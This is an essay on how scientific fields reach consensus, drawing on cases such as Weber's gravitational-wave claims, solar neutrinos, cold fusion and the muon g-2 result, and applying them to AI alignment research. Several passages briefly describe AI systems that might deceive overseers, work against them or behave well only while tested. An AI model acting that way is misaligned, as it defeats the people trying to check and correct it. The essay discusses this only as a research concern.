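# How Other Sciences Reach Consensus, and What Alignment Research Can Learn from Them

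## What does it mean for a science to agree, and why ask this about AI alignment?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they train it towards a stand-in, such as the approval of human raters. A system can do well by that stand-in while doing something nobody wanted. A more capable system might also behave well only while people are watching. This work is the technical core of AI safety, which Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes as the broad effort to prevent harm from AI through engineering, company procedures and public standards. Researchers have not agreed on how hard the central problem is or which methods will solve it. Other sciences have had similar disagreements, and some have resolved them.

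Alignment researchers could agree on facts about present systems, forecasts about more capable systems, or which research deserves effort. An experiment can check a fact about a present system, such as whether a certain training method makes a certain model lie less often. Whether the same method will still work on a system that outperforms its supervisors is a forecast, and nobody can run that experiment yet. Which research deserves effort depends on the forecast, along with money, talent and guesses about what other people will do.

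Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field's research programmes, shows how much the choice of programme depends on the forecasts. By its rough estimate, more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves better. The case for that work assumes, among other things, that progress will be smooth and that it will be hard for a model to deceive people at the first attempt. Researchers in the programme called "control" instead suppose that the system is already working against its overseers, and ask how to get useful work out of it anyway. Two researchers could accept every measurement made on current models and still disagree about which of these programmes to join. The leaders of the large AI companies have put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 0% to 25%.

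### Consensus, closure and paradigm

A scientific consensus is broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker wanted a stricter rule, under which there is no consensus if anyone in the expert community dissents, but Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, gives a good reason to reject it. If 100 scientists are each 95% likely to accept a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, while more than 90 of them almost always will. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would be silly to conclude that medicine has no consensus on the matter when doctors treat patients and universities teach students on the basis that HIV is the cause.

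This definition depends heavily on who counts as a "relevant expert". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which only 47% knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals would give a system the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown) and with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). Safety researchers broadly accept both ideas, but they made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, so the survey is a poor guide to what they think. It does show that how familiar an idea is among the relevant experts can depend on whether machine learning academics are counted as experts on alignment.

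Miller also treats consensus as a matter of acceptance more than belief. Accepting a claim means taking it for granted when reasoning with colleagues. Some eighteenth-century students of heat thought that "caloric", an invisible fluid, really existed, and others thought it a useful fiction, but both groups reasoned with it. Consensus is therefore easier to reach than it might sound, because alignment researchers would only need a set of claims they were all prepared to build on, not a shared worldview.

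Closure is the end of a live dispute within a field, whatever the cause. Evidence can end a dispute, but so can many other things. Soviet biologists agreed on Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation when those who rejected it risked the Gulag. A gentler case, which Miller takes from the philosopher John Beatty, is the 1956 report of the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about safe doses but hid this, so an outsider who read the report would have seen a consensus. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. The end of a dispute therefore doesn't show that the field reached the right answer.

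In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared problems, methods and model solutions that organise a mature field. Newtonian physicists shared a formalism (force equals mass times acceleration), a picture of what the world contains (particles of matter) and a stock of solved problems, which Kuhn called exemplars. The exemplars probably matter most for agreement, because students and the referees who judge their work have all worked through the same problems, such as the pendulum and the inclined plane, and so know what a good answer to a new problem looks like.

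Even so, Kuhn thought that a paradigm leaves scientists room for judgement. *The structure of scientific controversies* (Pirozelli, 2021) distinguishes why an individual scientist prefers a theory from how a whole community comes to agree on it, two questions that philosophers tend to merge. On Kuhn's account, individuals judge theories by values such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but competent people can apply those values differently to the same evidence. Each person may therefore have good reasons for their choice, but those reasons do not explain the consensus. Part of what brings their judgements together is education, which Kuhn thought was narrower in science than in any other field except perhaps orthodox theology.

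Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what goals and agents are), defines the term in *Pre-paradigmatic* as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm.

That addition may be generous. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) holds that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds a gap between how safety researchers define their field and which topics they treat as belonging to it. Großmann (2026) goes much further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment presumes a stable set of human values that nobody can identify, and that any concrete version of the goal is unsolvable. He may well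 be wrong, but researchers who still publish arguments about whether their goal makes sense have less in common than Dovetail's description suggests.

The label also suggests a remedy. Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. On that view, researchers with different outlooks need a result that impresses people who do not share the assumptions behind it. Explaining their assumptions to one another may be useful, but it will not produce a paradigm. The "pre-" also implies that a paradigm will arrive, which nothing in Kuhn guarantees.

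### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 11 judges must answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If they reach their answers independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the other ten votes add no information. This is an example of the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. The theorem also shows that voting can make matters worse. If each independent judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judge.

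The contrast is sharper for unanimity, which is closer to what people mean by consensus. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will all give the same answer only about once in 270 cases. When they do, they are right almost 99% of the time. A panel of copyists is always unanimous but still right only 60% of the time. An observer who meets a unanimous panel should therefore suspect that the question was easier than it looked or that the judges were not independent. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, points out that it is unclear in which real cases the theorem's conditions hold, or how anyone could tell.

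The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that the shared opinion of a guru's followers carries no more weight than the guru's own, and the same is true of the copying judges. But scientists rely on one another's results all the time, and large groups that divide up the work do better than isolated individuals. So an observer wants the evidence to be independent, rather than the people, and wants nothing except the truth to have pushed everyone the same way.

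Miller turns this into a test. A consensus probably amounts to knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, which means ruling out lucky guesses, shared error and motives that have nothing to do with truth. He names three conditions, each of which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The members share standards of evidence, and mean the same things by their terms.
- The agreement rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way.
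- The people who agree are socially diverse, with different employers, interests and backgrounds.

Without shared standards, there may be no real agreement to explain. Miller's example is the consensus document of the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo. On one account, delegates could support it because terms such as "reproductive rights" were vague enough for each of them to interpret differently. Still, people can agree without sharing much. Physicists disagree deeply about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics to describe the same experiments, so their consensus covers only the mathematics and its predictions.

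Varied evidence matters because a pattern that appears under several kinds of microscope is probably in the sample. Agreement that comes from varied pressures on the scientists gives no such assurance. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when a bacterium caused most of them. Three largely unrelated influences favoured this mistake. An eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from lasting treatment with antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

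Social diversity is the condition that philosophers dispute most. To defend it, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analyses. Tobacco companies are then found to have helped pay for all of the studies. The evidence still looks varied, but the funding now explains the agreement better than the truth does. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that more rigorous methods of weighing evidence can constrain scientists' interpretations, and that too much diversity makes this harder. He may be right about fields that have such methods, but in fields without a settled way to weigh evidence, such as alignment, an outsider can learn more from knowing who the researchers are and who pays them.

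Even if alignment researchers agreed tomorrow, their consensus would have trouble passing Miller's test. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as about 28%, but such checks are unlikely to be routine. Varied evidence is also harder to get in alignment. Researchers have to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent, and an advanced model might hide it when it detects a test. If the model can recognise every test, running ten different ones may add little evidence beyond the first. Researchers also can't easily check which tests are sound when nobody knows the right result in advance, a circular problem that sociologists of science call the experimenter's regress.

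As for diversity, many of the largest teams work inside the companies that build and sell the systems, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites the complaint that financial incentives often turn alignment work into product development. Agreement among these companies' employees would therefore be weaker evidence, on its own, than the number of people who agree suggests, though this doesn't make the companies' findings false.

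### Laudan's puzzle

In 1984, the philosopher Larry Laudan asked why scientists agree so widely on theories that they later replace, a puzzle that applies even to the healthiest sciences. *The Elusiveness of Consensus in Science* (Fuller, 2022) quotes a passage in which he compares scientists with a monastic order. Monks who share a permanent doctrine will naturally agree for a long time, but scientists have no such doctrine. They drop their central theories quite often, sometimes for an idea that was already available a decade earlier, yet most of them move together and soon agree again.

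The truth of scientific theories can't explain why scientists agree on them, because many turned out to be false. Habit or authority explains the agreement but makes it hard to see why scientists would ever switch theories. In *Science and Values*, Laudan wanted one account of both agreement and disagreement. He held that facts, methods and aims all constrain one another. He was arguing against the view that scientists settle disputes about facts by appeal to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appeal to shared aims, but have nothing left to appeal to if their aims differ. On Laudan's account, people can argue rationally about aims too, for instance by showing that nobody could achieve a given aim. Großmann's case against alignment is an argument of this kind. If Laudan is right, researchers may be able to resolve a dispute over what the field is for.

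Part of the answer is that a replaced theory can still be approximately true over the range that people had tested. Newton's equations follow from Einstein's for slow-moving bodies, and engineers still use them for bridges and satellites. Caloric theory and the acid theory of ulcers held up much less well. For alignment, though, the Newtonian case is more worrying, because a consensus that holds for every system tested so far but fails for more capable ones would look like knowledge until it mattered. Physicists could take their time finding the limits of Newton's theory, but as Navaie observes, nobody can ethically test an AI system to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe.

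Evidence can bring a field to agreement, and so can a common education, a dominant employer or a committee with a deadline. Which of these causes make a field more likely to agree on what is true, and which of the ones that do are available to alignment research?

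## How do scientific controversies end?

Between 1978 and 1982, more than thirty scholars took part in an American project on how disputes about science and technology finish. The book that came out of it, *Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan, contains several classifications of endings. Engelhardt called any ending "closure". The philosopher Ernan McMullin sorted endings by their cause, in a scheme that Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, summarises:

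- Resolution happens when evidence and argument end the dispute. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors once the answer matched their theory. Other physicists repeated the measurement until they agreed on a different value.
- Closure, a word McMullin used more narrowly than Engelhardt, happens when something outside the science, such as politics or the law, ends the dispute. In 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt, whose doctor gave him saccharin every day, told the toxicologist Harvey Wiley that anybody who called it harmful was an idiot, and Americans could buy saccharin over Wiley's objections.
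- Abandonment happens when the participants lose interest or die. The anatomists Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal never agreed on whether the nervous system is a continuous net or a collection of separate cells.

The examples don't fit the scheme neatly. Electron microscopes later showed that Cajal was right, so evidence did eventually resolve his dispute with Golgi. Saccharin came under suspicion again in the 1970s, and arguments about it continued until 2000.

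In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the first chapter of the same book, Tom Beauchamp called resolution "sound argument" and abandonment "natural death", and added endings by consensus, procedure and negotiation. A dispute ends by consensus when scientists accept that the results are good enough, though no single argument is decisive. Doctors agreed this way that smoking causes lung cancer, since nobody could run an experiment that made people smoke for thirty years. A dispute ends by procedure when people follow rules fixed in advance, as when a regulator approves a drug that has passed the required trials. It ends by negotiation when the parties strike a bargain that suits them, much as the geneticists did in 1956 when they presented a united front on radiation.

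Vallverdú adds a type of ending he calls mimetic. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate, and within 72 hours authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to ban it too, without running any tests of their own.

To classify a real dispute, a historian has to judge why people stopped arguing, and historians often disagree about that. From the early 1970s, the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit, which looks like a resolution. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards also describe another reading, in which the Mayo researchers tested vitamin C according to their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and their colleagues then denied Pauling a professional platform and blocked further trials.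 Both accounts could be accurate, because a profession can have good evidence against a claim and also shut out the person who made it.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Sociologists and philosophers have argued hardest over a case from physics. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent movements of mass send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Most physicists assumed that nobody could ever detect them, but Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, decided to try. APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* describes how he made solid aluminium cylinders, about 2 metres long and 1 metre in diameter, and hung them on steel wires. A wave of the right frequency should make a cylinder vibrate slightly, and sensors around its middle turned the vibrations into an electrical signal.

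The random motion of the bar's own atoms would also make it vibrate, so Weber placed another bar at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and looked for moments when both bars jumped together. Some jumps would coincide by chance. To estimate how many, he shifted one recording in time relative to the other and counted the matches again, since a passing gravitational wave could not cause a match between two different moments. If the unshifted recordings had more matches than the shifted ones, something had probably disturbed both bars at once.

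Weber announced in 1969 that he had found such an excess. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2020), he first claimed about two dozen events in 81 days, and in 1970 he claimed 311 in seven months. They seemed to come from the centre of the galaxy. But Weber was detecting about 1,000 times more than calculations from general relativity allowed. Physicists still took him seriously enough to build their own bars in Glasgow, Rome, Munich and several other places.

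Later experiments found none of the gravity waves Weber had claimed to detect. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported two of the negative results. Richard Garwin and James Levine, at IBM, had seen no signals in 18 days of serious data collection, and Anthony Tyson, at Bell Labs, had seen none in three months. At the rate Weber claimed in 1970, a detector as good as his should have detected about 26 events in 18 days.

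The detectors may not have been equally good. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins used the gravitational-wave case to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether strong gravitational waves are reaching the Earth. To find out whether a detector is good, they need to see whether it gives the right answer, but the right answer depends on whether strong waves are reaching the Earth.

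Most experimenters avoid this circle because they already know what success looks like. Collins had also studied a scientist who struggled to copy a new type of laser. Everyone agreed that the laser ought to work and could tell when it did, but nobody could tell by looking whether a gravitational wave detector worked.

A failed replication of Weber's experiment could mean that there were no gravitational waves to detect or that the experimenters lacked Weber's skill. Collins's *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981) describes how physicists with negative results hedged between these explanations. Their detector bars also differed, with Garwin and Levine's sensitive at 1,695 vibrations a second and Tyson's at 710. As late as 1978, two German physicists justified publishing another negative result on the ground that theirs was the closest copy of Weber's experiment and that all the others had deviated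 from it somehow.

David Douglass, of the University of Rochester, then found a bug in Weber's computer program that produced false coincidences. He also noticed that Weber had misread the time stamps on some Rochester data. According to the gravitational wave physicist Peter Saulson (2014) in *Joe Weber and the "original sin" of gravitational wave detection*, Weber had compared recordings made four hours apart that he believed were simultaneous, and had still found a significant excess of coincidences.

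Meanwhile, Garwin became the first to state in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and Collins thinks this prompted others to do the same. In June 1974 he attacked Weber's work at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and he continued the argument in letters to *Physics Today*. He pointed out that if Weber's events were real, the universe would turn all its energy into gravitational waves within about 50 million years. The universe is billions of years old, so its energy should already have run out.

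By about 1975, hardly anyone outside Weber's circle believed him, but he kept announcing detections until his death in 2000.

In September 2015 the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detected a gravitational wave from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light years away. This did not vindicate Weber, because his critics had never denied that gravitational waves exist, only that his bars had detected them. The wave LIGO detected was far too weak for an aluminium bar to detect, and its strength fitted the theory that had made Weber's results so implausible. LIGO's scientists had also taken care to avoid his mistakes, for instance by having colleagues secretly plant false signals in the data.

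### Did the evidence end it?

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks physicists rejected Weber for good reasons. In his view, experimenters have several strategies for deciding whether to trust an instrument. They can check that a new spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen before using it on an unknown substance. They can rule out other causes one at a time, or see whether a different kind of instrument gives the same result. None of these strategies guarantees a correct answer, but an experimenter who uses several of them has reasons for confidence that don't depend on liking the result.

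Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber had complained about their method of analysis, so they ran his preferred method on their own data, and still saw nothing. They also calibrated their bars by injecting pulses of known energy, which they could detect with their own method but not with Weber's. Franklin thinks all this, along with Weber's bug and four-hour mistake, made the critics far more credible than Weber, even though physicists had no formal rule for how many errors a person may make before others stop believing him.

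The four-hour mistake is probably the most damaging item on the list because it avoids the regress. Two recordings made four hours apart should show no excess whether or not gravitational waves exist, so Weber had accidentally run a test with a known right answer and failed it.

Collins replies that calibration did not have to end the argument, because a determined defender can always deny that an artificial pulse is a good stand-in for a gravitational wave. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the calibration tests at all. Instead, Weber admitted that his critics' method was better at finding short pulses, which is what most physicists expected gravitational waves to be, and concluded that the real waves must be longer. This is an example of the regress, because he used his detector's output to decide what the waves were like and then used that conclusion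 to defend the detector. The critics also looked for long pulses and found none.

Collins also says that Franklin misread him, and that he never claimed the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. If so, their positions are closer than their heated exchange suggests, because the physicists could have made a reasoned judgement, as Franklin holds, even if the evidence did not force them to make it, as Collins holds. Franklin also grants, in his *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational wave case is not typical of physics, because in most experiments the calibration signal is plainly an adequate stand-in for the real one. The regress therefore threatens physics as a whole less than a reader of Collins might fear. It should matter most where nobody has yet seen what they are looking for, as with some of the behaviours that AI safety researchers test for.

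Franklin better explains why physicists were right to disbelieve Weber. If Garwin had been more polite, the field would probably have reached the same conclusion a few years later, because the bug and the time stamps would still have been there.

Collins's account explains the timing better. Several groups had negative results by 1973, but they only began to speak plainly after Garwin did. Garwin's attack also had a personal trigger. Douglass told Inside Science that Weber had at one point planned to retract, and that Garwin went public because Weber never did. But Garwin was objecting to a real error, so social factors alone don't explain his attack.

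Collins's approach also makes better sense of what happened afterwards. Critics had accused Weber of adjusting the threshold at which he counted a signal until he got the result he wanted. In 1976 he published a detailed defence, with data showing an excess across a wide range of thresholds. Franklin himself reports, in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, that nobody tried to answer it, and takes this as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Ignoring the paper was probably a sensible use of physicists' time, but they did so because of Weber's record, without examining the new data.

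Physicists never agreed on what had caused Weber's signals. Saulson says people have proposed many technical explanations, but none has been generally accepted. He thinks this is why the field kept revisiting the episode for decades. Of Beauchamp's types, consensus fits the case better than sound argument. Physicists had more than enough reason to conclude that Weber was wrong, even though they didn't know the source of his error.

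### Black boxes

Garwin's energy argument worked without anyone examining Weber's apparatus, because it showed that a physicist who accepted Weber's waves would also have to give up much of astronomy. The French sociologist Bruno Latour based a general account of closure on how much else a dissenter would have to reject. Engineers draw a black box on a diagram to represent machinery when they need to know only its inputs and outputs. In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour applied the term to scientific claims that people use without asking how anyone established them. A claim becomes a black box when its supporters have tied it to so many other accepted results, instruments and institutions that a doubter would have to challenge those too. This is always possible in principle, but few people have enough money, time or reputation to do it.

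Weber spent much of his later career defending his old result with other claims that physicists found hard to believe. To explain why his bars were so sensitive, he suggested in 1970 that the metal might store energy that a weak gravitational wave could release. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested the idea by sending pulses too faint to detect into a bar for two months, and none of them became detectable. In 1981 Weber proposed preparing a bar in an unusual quantum state, and by 1984 he was relying on a new theory of scattering that also had startling consequences for neutrinos.

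Latour's account explains why closed questions stay closed, but the difficulty of reopening a question is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. Doctors who suspected that bacteria caused ulcers had to challenge accepted physiology, which was also a black box but was wrong on this point. A claim that depends on many others is more trustworthy only if people have tested those others separately. Much of the physics behind Garwin's argument had passed such tests, while the belief that bacteria could not survive in the stomach had not been tested enough. Researchers who look for black boxes in citation networks face the same limitation.

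Alignment research seems to have few black boxes of either sort. A researcher who rejects the assumptions behind the "control" programme can join a different one without giving up any instrument or theory she relies on. Dissenting is easy, which is healthy in a young field, but it also lets disputes continue for as long as people care to have them.

### Why scientists convert at different times

Latour says little about why one scientist gives up a dispute years before another. Kuhn's explanation was that scientists who share values such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity can still apply them differently. One of his examples was the Copernican system, which put the sun at the centre in place of the Earth. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older system until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also harder to reconcile with the physics of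 the day, which held that stones fall because they tend to move towards the centre of the universe. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation with either system, but Copernicus didn't need a special mechanism for each planet to explain, in outline, why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Before Kepler's revision, astronomers who cared mostly about accuracy therefore had no reason to switch, and those who cared mostly about consistency with physics had a reason not to. Those who cared mostly about simplicity had to decide whether to judge the system by its calculations or by its explanation of the planets' motion.

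People who weigh values differently can still reach the same conclusion. The physicists who discovered weak neutral currents, an effect of one of the basic forces of nature, worked in one large team at the Gargamelle detector. Some found a single photograph of a neutrino striking an electron especially convincing. For others, the decisive evidence was a statistical difference between where their candidate events occurred and where stray neutrons would have produced false ones. Pirozelli calls a theory "dominant" when it beats its rivals by every standard used in its field. Scientists then do not need to agree on the standards. But he doubts that dominance is common, and theories do not start out dominant.

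On Pirozelli's reading, Kuhn described a new theory as spreading through a field in a wave. A few scientists adopt it early, sometimes because they find it beautiful. If their work goes well, their results persuade some of their colleagues. Those colleagues produce further results, which persuade people with more demanding standards. This gradual spread depends on scientists differing in judgement, because otherwise everyone would switch at the same moment or nobody would.

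Two scientists can come to accept a new theory many years apart even when neither has reasoned badly. Suppose that each new result is three times as likely if the new theory is true as if the old one is. A scientist who starts out thinking the theories are equally likely will be 90% confident in the new one after two such results. A colleague who starts at 5% will need five results to become that confident. If results arrive every few years, that difference could take up a good part of a career. A third scientist, who thinks the results are just as likely under the old theory, will never become more confident in the new one. The chemist Joseph Priestley, who rejected the oxygen theory to the end, may have been in a similar position.

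Kuhn's wave therefore depends on a supply of results that are more likely on one view than on the other, and on both sides agreeing about which view each result favors. Alignment researchers have plenty of results, but many don't meet these conditions. For instance, a model that behaves well in every test won't change the mind of a pessimist who expects a deceptive model to pass the same tests.

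## When does an experiment or a trial settle a dispute?

The two sides of a dispute often interpret a failed prediction differently, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) explained why. To derive a prediction from a theory, a physicist has to add assumptions about how the instruments work and what else might affect the result. If the prediction fails, either the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment alone doesn't show which. According to the philosopher Sandra Harding, Duhem concluded in 1906 that there are no crucial experiments, meaning tests that refute one theory for certain and leave its rival unrefuted.

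One of Duhem's examples was Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment, which showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles implied the opposite, so many physicists took the experiment as proof that light is a wave. Duhem objected that a follower of Newton could keep the particles and change some other assumption, such as how water acts on them. He also doubted that waves and particles were the only possibilities. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in packets, though they were nothing like Newton's particles.

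Duhem was writing about physics, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later made a broader claim about all knowledge. Gillies argues in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that the usual label "Duhem-Quine thesis" conflates the two claims. Duhem's narrower claim is enough to make it hard to tell which assumption a failed prediction counts against. It doesn't follow that all excuses for a failed prediction are equally good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* criticizes scholars in many disciplines for appealing to such arguments too casually. Duhem himself thought that physicists' good sense would eventually tell them which assumption to give up. That can take decades, though some experiments have made the choice much easier than others.

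### The missing solar neutrinos

Nuclear reactions in the sun produce neutrinos, particles that nearly always pass straight through the Earth. From the late 1960s the chemist Raymond Davis tried to count them with a huge tank of dry-cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom into radioactive argon, which Davis could extract and count. He found about a third of the number that models of the sun implied. Either he was missing some of the argon, or the solar models were wrong, or something happened to the neutrinos on their way to Earth that physicists hadn't accounted for.

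Scientists chose which of these to blame based on what they already trusted. Suppose that Davis counted correctly, and that a particle physicist is 90% sure that neutrinos don't change on the way but only 60% sure of the solar model. An astronomer is 60% sure about the neutrinos and 90% sure of the solar model. Suppose also that there would be no shortfall if both assumptions were true, and that the shortfall is equally likely if either or both are false. The physicist should end up 78% sure that neutrinos don't change and 13% sure of the solar model, while the astronomer should end up with those figures reversed. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but they now disagree more than before.

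Other detectors also found too few neutrinos, and the size of the shortfall varied with the neutrinos' energy. That made it hard to attribute the shortfall to an error in Davis's experiment. *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* gives the two remaining explanations, that the solar models were incomplete or that neutrinos changed type. Neutrinos come in three types, called electron, muon and tau. The sun makes only electron neutrinos, and Davis's tank could detect only those.

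The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) was a tank of 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, 2 km underground in Ontario. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus a neutrino can break apart in two ways. Only an electron neutrino can do it the first way, but all three types are equally likely to do it the second way. By counting both kinds of event, physicists could work out how many electron neutrinos and how many neutrinos in total were arriving. If neutrinos kept their type, the two numbers would match, however many the sun was making. If some had changed type, the total would be larger. The physicist Herbert Chen had proposed this use of heavy water in 1985, so physicists knew years in advance what each outcome would mean.

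In 2001 the SNO team compared its count of electron neutrinos with one from a Japanese detector that was partly sensitive to the other types, and the two didn't match. A year later Ahmad, Allen and colleagues reported both counts from the same tank in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*. Only about a third of the neutrinos were electron neutrinos. *Review of Solar Neutrino Experiments* puts the evidence for a change of type at 5.3 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million times. McDonald reports in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results* that the total agreed well with the solar models. So Davis and the astronomers had both been right, and the mistake was in the particle physics.

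This settled a dispute that had lasted more than thirty years because both counts measured neutrinos from the same sun in the same water. An error in the solar model would have changed both counts by the same proportion, so physicists didn't have to resolve the argument about the sun first. They went on to measure how neutrinos change. The SNO team also prepared to count neutrinos of all types again with a different kind of instrument, a grid of helium-filled counters, which Poon describes in *Recent Results from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory*. A separate experiment in Japan soon found that the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos, produced by nuclear reactors, disappear in a way that fitted the same explanation.

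### Cold fusion

Physicists settled the dispute over cold fusion much faster. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode, and the cell gave off more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Many laboratories already owned the equipment or could buy it, and within weeks they were trying to repeat the experiment. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, a sign of fusion, but withdrew the claim within days because its detector also responded to heat. In early May a Caltech group told a meeting of physicists that it had found neither excess heat nor neutrons. By November a US Department of Energy panel had found no convincing evidence of fusion.

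Supporters replied that the critics had used the wrong palladium or hadn't run their cells for long enough. Nobody could prove otherwise, and the same difficulty had prolonged the argument over Weber's gravitational waves. Unlike Weber's critics, though, physicists had seen plenty of fusion before and knew what else it should produce. A cell that made one watt of heat by the ordinary fusion of deuterium would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who worked beside it for a few hours, yet Fleischmann and Pons had survived working beside theirs. To argue that the heat came from fusion, supporters therefore had to propose a new kind that made almost no radiation, and few physicists were willing to accept one because of a result that most laboratories couldn't reproduce.

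Scientists rejected cold fusion quickly because the experiment was cheap to repeat, but failed replications alone might have left room to argue about technique. The absence of the neutrons that fusion should produce mattered because it didn't depend on anyone's skill in preparing palladium. A few enthusiasts still work on cold fusion, and in 2019 a group funded by Google reported that it had looked again and found no sign of it.

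### The muon, and a prediction that moved

A better experiment does little to settle a dispute if the mistake is in the prediction. The muon is a short-lived particle much like the electron, but 207 times as heavy. It behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists describe its strength with a number called g. The simplest quantum theory predicts that g is exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Undiscovered particles would also affect g, so a gap between the measured and predicted values might reveal them.

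Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory found such a gap in the early 2000s. Fermilab later repeated the experiment with the same magnet but mostly new equipment. Both experiments sent muons around the magnet and measured how fast the direction of their magnetism drifted away from their direction of travel, a rate that depends on g minus 2. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) reported excellent agreement with Brookhaven's result. The two results combined were 4.2 standard deviations above the prediction, a gap that chance would produce about once in 40,000 tries.

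The Fermilab team had taken great care to prevent wishful thinking. Physicists from outside the collaboration set one of its clocks to a secret rate, and each analysis group added a hidden offset of its own, so nobody could learn the true answer until the analysis was complete and frozen. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reported the final result after six years of data collection. It was over four times as precise as Brookhaven's and barely different from the 2021 average. But by then the gap between measurement and prediction had gone, because the prediction had changed. The figures below give (g − 2)/2 in hundred-billionths.

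| | Measured average | Prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 (published in 2020) | 251 ± 59 |
| 2025 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38 ± 63 |

The prediction came from the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, a group of more than 100 theorists. In Scientific American's *Do Wobbling Muons Point the Way to New Physics?*, one member described its task as finding a consensus value from all the available information. Nearly all of the change came from one term, the effect of short-lived particles made of quarks. In 2020 the theorists derived this term from experiments that collide electrons with their antimatter counterparts and count what comes out, mostly pairs of particles called pions. A European collaboration called BMW instead calculated it from first principles on supercomputers, by dividing space and time into a grid, or lattice, and got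 a larger number. In *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) claim that the calculation "overturned the theoretical consensus" and removed the gap entirely.

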